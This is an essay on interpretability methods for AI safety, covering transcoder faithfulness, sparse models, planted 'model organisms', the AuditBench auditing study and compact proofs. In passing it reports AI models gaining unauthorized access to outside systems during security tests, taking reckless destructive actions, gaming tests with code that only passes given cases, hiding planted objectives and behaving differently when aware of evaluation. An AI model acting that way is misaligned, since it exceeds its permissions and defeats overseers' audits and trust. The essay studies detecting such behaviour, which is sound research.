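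High scores don't show that the copy uses the same mechanisms as the trained model. A more direct test is to make the same change inside both models and compare the effects. In *Circuit Tracing*, the effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Reproducing more of the MLP output may not be the right aim. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, made a copy of Gemma 3 4B by keeping only the most active neurons in its MLP layers and training a small linear correction. This copy reproduced the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did, but its next-token probabilities were closer to the original's. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to have little effect on what the model predicts.

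They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, these copies made up a large share of the feature activity in late layers, often about half. The remaining features varied more between training runs and didn't match how the original layer responds to small changes in its input, which is a reason to be cautious about them when they appear in a graph. Some of them still represent things that single neurons don't. Transcoders had features for specific two-word phrases in 75.6% of the cases tested, while neurons had them in almost none. Where neurons are good enough, researchers can trace circuits in the original model without a learned copy, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* does.

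### A feature that the original doesn't have

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can learn a computation that the original network doesn't perform. The original takes a list of numbers, most of them zero, and outputs the absolute value of each, using one ReLU for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on this network normally learns one feature for each ReLU, which matches the original's computation. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to p and output p, although the original processes p like any other input.

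The sparsity penalty encourages the extra feature because it reduces the number of active features. With the correct solution, p activates three features, one for each 1. A single feature can instead compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and write the result to the first three outputs. On p it gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is correct with only one active feature. That is two fewer active features whenever p occurs, or an average of 0.1 fewer per input if p makes up 5% of the data.

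To get this saving, the transcoder also has to keep the three ordinary features from responding to p. In Olah's experiment, they had rotated so that they stayed off. As an illustration, suppose the first becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) and the other two change in the same way. For inputs with no negative numbers, the first three outputs are then:

| Input | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
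| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The copy is completely wrong on the last input, but inputs like this are rare when most numbers are zero, so the mistake adds little to the training loss. Olah found that the strength of the effect depended on how often the point was repeated multiplied by how strongly training favored sparsity. Ordinary web text contains many repeated passages, such as software licenses, so transcoders for language models could have the same problem.

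The two networks give the same output at p, but they respond differently to small changes. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, only the first output of the original rises. In the copy, the extra feature rises to 3.1 − 2 = 1.1, and all three outputs rise with it. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output. For the three numbers in p, the two Jacobians are:

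| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, change in x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, change in x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, change in x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy, change in any of the three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah added a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the Jacobians:

penalty = ‖J_original − J_copy‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between entries. In the illustration it is 6, because six entries differ by 1. Calculating a whole Jacobian takes a lot of computation for a large layer, so Olah compared how the two networks respond to a small push in a random direction. On average, this gives the same result up to a constant factor. With this penalty, the extra feature disappeared, but the ordinary features for the three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

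Olah calls the note very preliminary and mentions two difficulties. A transcoder can learn to match the Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active, which defeats the purpose. A perfect match may also be undesirable if the original uses superposition. When a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating it would produce one large response and perhaps nine small ones that are only side effects.

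### Copies that skip a step

Cross-layer transcoders can also satisfy the sparsity penalty by merging two steps of a computation into one. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to check whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. Their cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs, but it had no active features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would show one step where the network takes two. Separate transcoders for each layer kept both steps.

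The shortcut adds little to the training penalty because a feature that is already active can write to more layers. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. Writing equally strongly to four layers instead of one only doubles that length, since √4 = 2, whereas using a separate feature in each layer would incur about four times the penalty of a single feature.

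The researchers saw a similar difference in Gemma 2 2B, which has memorized the MIT software license and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. With a cross-layer transcoder, the graph looked like a memorized link from the license's words to "sell". Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. This supports the per-layer version, but nobody knows for certain which mechanism Gemma uses, and the researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer version could be right.

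One commenter suggested testing the toy on inputs other than the 16 it was built for, and cared about a copy's mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions there. The researchers replied that correct predictions don't make a copy faithful, because two different methods of multiplying can give the same answer for every pair of numbers. The difference in method matters more to someone who wants to know whether a model actually performed an intermediate step than to someone who only wants to predict its outputs.

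### Training a sparse model from the start

Another approach is to train a model that people can understand directly, without a simplified copy. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

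They tested these models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do each task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One circuit, with only nine connections, determines whether a piece of text is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

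Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a high average means that the list is nested. But the average also depends on length: two opening brackets in 20 tokens give 0.1, while two in 100 tokens give 0.02, which is lower than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the full model would fail to close long nested lists properly. It failed on new inputs as predicted, which is strong evidence for their account. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

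The main drawback is that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers struggled to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable, and they don't expect the approach to produce a frontier model.

They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two with bridges, which translate activations from one model to the other before every attention and MLP layer. Training required that the dense model's predictions stay much the same when part of the computation ran in the sparse model. The researchers then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code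 should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. A bridged sparse model is still a simplified copy, so researchers again have to establish that it is mechanistically faithful.

Pruning can also turn a sparse model into a misleading copy of itself. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller. But pruning also found a circuit for the nonsense task of following a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". That circuit was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, while a circuit for the real task, correctly choosing "she" or "he", used about 10. In one circuit for the real task, a head that had attended strongly to the name attended equally to every word after pruning. Other circuits contained nodes that responded to different things than they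 had before pruning.

The clearest failure was on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned the model using only sentences about two people of different genders. On these sentences, a model can choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences about two people of the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits followed the second rule and got almost all the same-gender sentences wrong.

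Drori blames the pruning method and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a mistake. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which may be more faithful. A commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the removed nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't succeed only because the effects of the ablations happen to cancel out. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) avoids task-specific pruning and examines whether people can understand individual weights across all the text used in training.

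### Checking the copy's explanation on the original

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an attribution graph is first of all an explanation of the replacement model, and is true of the original only if the replacement is faithful. Researchers usually judge faithfulness by comparing the two models' outputs, but this can't distinguish between different mechanisms that produce the same outputs on every test. Biologists face a similar problem when they study mice to learn about people.

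The usual reply is that researchers test the explanation on the original model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and its graph contains a feature for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for California, Claude itself answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the Texas feature's role, the answer probably wouldn't have changed in this way. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests reduce the problem, but they don't think the tests remove it, because the features that researchers change still belong to the transcoder.

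The checks are also much less detailed than the graphs' predictions. *Circuit Tracing* reports that its researchers typically changed several features at once, tried a range of layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. They could usually confirm the direction of an effect.

In Olah's toy model, this kind of check could fail to reveal that the copy has a feature the original lacks. Suppose a later layer reads the outputs of the absolute-value network, and researchers add the extra feature's output, (1, 1, 1), to them. The later layer would respond as the copy predicts, because it receives the same numbers in both cases. The experiment would seem to confirm the extra feature because it tests only the effect of that output, not how the original produces it. Changing x₁ alone would expose the mistake, since only one output of the original would change.

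## When does a simplified account lead to a wrong conclusion about safety?

An error in a simplified account may do no harm until someone relies on the part that is wrong. Someone assessing a model's safety might conclude from an account of its mechanisms that the model contains no harmful mechanism, that a detector that works on planted behavior will also find behavior that arose in ordinary training, that the model will behave on new inputs as the account predicts, or that removing a circuit will remove the behavior attributed to it. Each of these conclusions depends on something that simplified accounts usually leave out.

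### Good averages can hide rare behavior

Suppose a model does something harmful on one input in 10,000, and an account of the model leaves out the mechanism responsible. The account can still match the model on 99.99% of inputs. The omission also barely changes loss recovered. If the full model has a loss of 2.0, ablating everything raises it to 5.0, and the account's loss is 8 points too high on the rare inputs alone, then the account's average loss is 2.0008 and it recovers (5.0 − 2.0008) ÷ (5.0 − 2.0), or 99.97%. Few published accounts score close to that. Huang and colleagues accepted a program as a description of a small transformer if the two agreed on 90% of inputs, so an accepted program could miss a behavior a thousand times as common.

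Testing on more inputs helps only slowly:

| Random test inputs | Chance that none of them triggers the behavior |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 46,000 | 1.0% |

A service that handled ten million similar requests a day would meet the behavior about 1,000 times a day.

Real cases can be much rarer than this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of these by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a group of transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as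 severe.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million. But all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and most of the other transcripts didn't involve that situation. Among the 141,000 transcripts from security tests where Claude might have had internet access, the rate was about one in 47,000. An average over many situations is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in the one that matters, and researchers may not know in advance which one that is.

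Looking inside the model could in principle avoid this problem, because a mechanism exists in the weights even when no input activates it. But the usual tools are trained on activations from ordinary text, so a mechanism that such text rarely activates has little influence on them. Even large sparse autoencoders don't fully reconstruct the activations, so someone who finds no harmful feature in one has searched only the part it captures.

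To conclude that a mechanism is absent, researchers need to know something about the behavior that the simplified account leaves unexplained. In a very small network, they can check every input. In a larger one, they can search for the inputs where the account's predictions differ most from the model's outputs, instead of averaging over random inputs. A search that finds no large difference doesn't prove that none exists, but it is better evidence than high average agreement.

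Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. For unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. One of its arguments against pervasive misalignment relies on experience with adversarially designed training processes. By itself, this argument supports only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". That seems right, because it's unclear how far experience with deliberately altered models applies to other models.

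### Finding a behavior that somebody planted

Safety researchers often test their methods on models in which they have planted a known behavior, such as a hidden loyalty or a false belief. They call these "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. The planted behavior provides ground truth, as the program does in a compiled transformer, but a model organism is otherwise a full language model. Most model organisms are made by narrow fine-tuning, or further training on a small range of examples.

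Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such models can be unrealistically easy to investigate. They examined 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. The others gave harmful advice, hid a word in a guessing game or, in one case, had learned to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers.

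The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the planted behavior. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across texts. When they translated the average difference for the cat-loving model into tokens, they still got "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added such differences to a model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, its answers became more like the fine-tuning data.

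They then asked an AI agent to work out what each model had learned. With this information and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the test models. An agent without the information identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the information gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

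The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by always representing that subject. When the researchers replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the average difference with its value before fine-tuning, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested, and the loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them.

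Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also removed most of the traces. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents made a clear difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agents mostly failed. One model also learned the false facts less well when its training data was mixed.

A detector can do very well on planted behaviors because it picks up a side effect of how they were planted. These test models lack the variety of ordinary training. A harmful tendency that arose gradually from millions of different examples might have no single average difference to find. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training as possible while preserving the planted behavior.

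### From one auditing game to 56 models

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams of researchers tried to find a language model's hidden objective. The company had trained the model to exploit flaws in how training scores its answers, known as reward hacking, and not to reveal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. This was encouraging, but four attempts on one model can't show which tools work in general, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer.

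Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior with either documents that describe it or example conversations that show it. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior, using a weaker and a stronger method. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

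With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had made the model:

| How the behavior was planted | Training not to admit it | Average effect of the internal tools |
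|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Weaker | About zero |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 percentage points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 percentage points |

Researchers who tested only the models in the first row would have concluded that the internal tools help. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which row most resembles a future model with a harmful tendency of its own. They also note that all 56 models come from narrow fine-tuning, so even the harder ones may be easier to audit than a model whose behavior emerged more diffusely.

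A tool could also find relevant evidence without leading to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. Across all the models, though, sparse autoencoders helped little.

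Some of these test models may also be unrealistic in their ordinary behavior. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal note from 2026, looked at a smaller set of AuditBench models based on Qwen 3 14B. Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or company from the training documents, although the prompts did not. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt. One model, when asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, brought up the fictional system's habit of praising people. The team also found that most test models had less consistent preferences than the models they came from.

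Commenters disputed how much this shows. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the Qwen models were not the basis for its main results, and that one fault, a breakdown in their reasoning before answering, probably came from training them without written reasoning. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, since a model trained to be poetic would be expected to follow precise instructions less well, but agreed that the planted behaviors were too conspicuous for testing audits. A separate group of researchers commented that they could detect AuditBench's behaviors 73% of the time with a tool that looks for leaked training material. They warned that a future deceptive model would not have such leaks, so detecting behaviors this way could make an auditing tool seem more effective than it is.

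Arcadia Alignment suggests that the right test model depends on the purpose. An extreme model may be best for testing whether a safeguard holds up in bad conditions. To learn how a harmful tendency would look in practice, researchers need a model that acquired it through a plausible training process and otherwise behaves normally. The conclusion that a detector will work on natural behavior would be much better supported if the detector had succeeded on behaviors planted in several different ways and on some that nobody planted.

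### What developers conclude from internal evidence

Developers do have examples of unplanted behavior, and they now examine them with interpretability tools. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, describes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's monitoring has relied on sparse autoencoder features for concepts chosen in advance, such as deception, reward hacking and distress. This can flag suspicious transcripts in a very large set, but it isn't designed to find a problem for which nobody has chosen a concept.

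In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. That is a stronger claim than that certain features are active. A feature for rule-breaking might respond simply because the text describes someone breaking a rule, whether that is the model or somebody else. The claim of awareness would have more support if changing the feature changed what the model did next, and if the feature stayed inactive when the model described similar actions by other people.

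The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports how often the model recognizes that it is in a test. A system with interpretability tools examines each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioral audits, and another model scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached this score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

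In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behavior. The effect could matter a good deal. Suppose a model would behave harmfully in 1% of situations, but never does so in the 43% where it is aware of a test. If its behavior is otherwise unaffected, the audit would measure a rate of 0.57%. The error would be larger if awareness were most common in the situations where harmful behavior is most likely. Repeating the same tests with the internal signs of awareness suppressed would give a more direct estimate, provided the suppression affected nothing else.

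AuditBench offers some evidence of how well such tools work, though it used different models and different sparse autoencoders from Anthropic's. Later use of the model is another check. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security spent 24 hours testing the model before Anthropic's staff could use it as an agent. They ran about 12 assessments and found no coherent misaligned goals. The most concerning behaviors appeared only later, when Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company. This shows that finding no problem in a brief search can be weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that the tools failed, because the search was short and interpretability was only part of it.

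### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The simplified bracket matchers and the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for nested lists both matched the model on familiar inputs. On new inputs, the bracket matchers were wrong because the parts they left out mattered, while the circuit correctly predicted a failure because the parts it left out did not.

One way to deal with the omitted parts is to assume that they lower the model's accuracy as much as possible. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to turn an explanation into a proof that a model's accuracy is at least a certain value. In effect, a compact proof is an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with the values that would lower accuracy most, so the bound holds whatever those parts do.

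The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1.

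For the sequence 49, 49, 49, 50, this factor gives the 50 about 53% of the attention, and the three 49s share the other 47%. If the head copies every number equally well, the output favors 50 by a small margin. Small irregularities elsewhere in the network could reverse this result, so a proof has to either show that they are too small to do so or count the model as wrong on this sequence.

The simplest proof runs the model on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, and it would be hopeless for a language model. A shorter proof uses the structure of the network. It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the model gets all the relevant sequences of this kind right, mathematics guarantees that it also gets the longer list of mixed sequences right. Still shorter proofs examine parts of the network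 separately or describe them with only one or two main directions:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also consider parts of the network separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output | 63.3% | 2 million |
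| Same, with a cruder limit on what this leaves out | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee weakens as the proof must use worst-case assumptions for more of the network. The proofs in the last two rows simplify the same part, so the large difference between their guarantees comes from how tightly each can bound the remainder.

The guarantees also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some proofs treat the head's attention as if it varied only with the size of the number. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models where this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a general way to judge explanations, where a tighter guarantee indicates accuracy and a shorter proof indicates simplicity. A circuit can get a high faithfulness score because it happens to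 work well with the replacement values, but that can't improve a guarantee that covers the worst case.

The main obstacle is that a proof has to assume errors add up unless it can explain why they cancel. Suppose ten parts of a network each add an unexplained error of 0.1, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 0.3. Without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices that the network multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. Language models have far more layers where this could happen, and they also have MLP layers and layer normalization, which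 these small models lacked.

One suggestion is that future methods could assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. That would give better figures for larger models, but it would make a proof less useful for safety, because a rare harmful mechanism isn't typical.

Even a proof of this kind can guarantee overall accuracy without ruling out a rare, dangerous behavior. A minimum accuracy of 95.31% allows the model to be wrong on about 787,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, and a behavior that occurs on one sequence in 10,000 affects fewer than 1,700. To rule out such a behavior, the proof would have to cover every input, or at least every input of the dangerous kind. It would also need a formal definition of the behavior. Finding the largest number is easy to define formally, but nobody has a formal definition of deceiving a user.

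### Does removing the circuit remove the behavior?

Even a correct account of how a model normally does something can omit other ways it could do it. In GPT-2, for example, backup heads took over when researchers ablated the main heads that copy names. If the behavior had been harmful, removing only the main heads would have done little to prevent it.

Removal sometimes works. After Chen and colleagues cut one of the two sets of connections they had found, GPT-2 could only guess between names. Researchers therefore have to test each removal on more than the prompts they used to find the circuit.

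A striking result on a narrow set of prompts can lead readers to conclude too much. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) provide an example in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, 100 prompts made from templates, each with a secret word, an instruction to hide it, and a question asking for it. They counted an answer as deceptive if it did not reveal the word. Using transcoders, they found 112 features that seemed related to deception, then picked the ten that occurred most often. Changing these ten in the negative direction made the model reveal the word on every prompt where it had previously hidden it.

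They conclude that such features could help detect malicious behavior early. But a model that keeps a word secret because it was instructed to is being obedient, and the features may have more to do with confidentiality than with lying. The change was also more drastic than removing the features, because it subtracted five times each feature's activation. A feature at 2 went to −8 instead of 0.

Some of the effect may have come simply from disrupting the model. Strengthening the same features should have made the model more secretive, and it did so on 21% of the prompts where the model had revealed the word. But it also made the model reveal the word on half of the prompts where it had kept it secret. Pushing just two of the features in the negative direction produced the full effect, compared with an average of 45.8% for other pairs from the top ten. Those two features probably matter for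 these prompts, but the experiment didn't test whether changing them would stop the model from misleading someone for its own reasons. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model, one set of transcoders and one strength of steering.

A claim that removing a circuit eliminates a harmful behavior would be more convincing if the behavior stayed absent across different wordings and situations, if researchers had looked for backups with the main circuit already disabled, and if the model's other abilities were intact. The last condition matters because damage that leaves a model unable to do most things well may also stop the harmful behavior.

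### Are toy models worth the effort?

Some critics think these difficulties count against the whole approach. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large AI models are complex systems and that trying to explain them through their smallest parts is misguided. They would rather study broad patterns of activity across the network. Another critic attributed what they saw as the field's relatively poor results to toy problems, hand-picked models and tasks, and a lack of scalability.

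The name-completion circuit partly supports this criticism, since Elimadi had to include almost half of GPT-2's connections to preserve 95% of its performance. But broader patterns of activity can mislead people too, so researchers still need to check what those patterns represent. In AuditBench, a tool that changed the model's activations along a direction associated with honesty lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the altered models often produced false confessions, which the agent pursued.

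Neel Nanda, who led the study of modular addition, takes a less sweeping view. He thinks theoretically minded researchers too often form elegant hypotheses about toy models and never check whether real language models work that way, which he considers a crucial mistake. Real models are messy, and people eventually need to understand that mess. Barez and colleagues describe a "pragmatic" branch of interpretability that follows a similar principle, judging methods by how well they perform on tasks that stand in for real safety problems. They say the risks of using interpretability for safety include neglecting other work and gaining false confidence from partial understanding.

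Testing on real tasks is also difficult, because nobody knows the right answer for the most important ones. To measure how often a method finds hidden objectives, a researcher needs models known to have them, and again faces the problem of making test models realistic.

Defenders of toy problems point out that more people can work on them, each attempt takes less time, and researchers can isolate one part of a difficult problem. A new method may be too immature to justify a large experiment, and if it fails on a toy problem, researchers can drop it before putting much work into it. Toy models may also have properties that today's language models lack but later ones might acquire.

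AuditBench partly supports this defense. It developed its tools with quick tests on 12 of the models because a full investigation for every design decision was impractical. Without these tests, far fewer versions could have been tried. But some tools that did well in the quick tests failed to help the agent in full investigations. Quick tests can save a lot of effort on bad methods, but the methods that pass still need a full investigation.

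Dropping a method because it fails on a toy model is reasonable only if the toy is easier than the real problem in the relevant way. This seems to be true for compact proofs. Their worst-case errors became unmanageable in a network with one layer and one head, and it's hard to see why more layers would make them smaller. Gross and colleagues could find this problem because their models were small enough for them to check each guarantee against the true accuracy.
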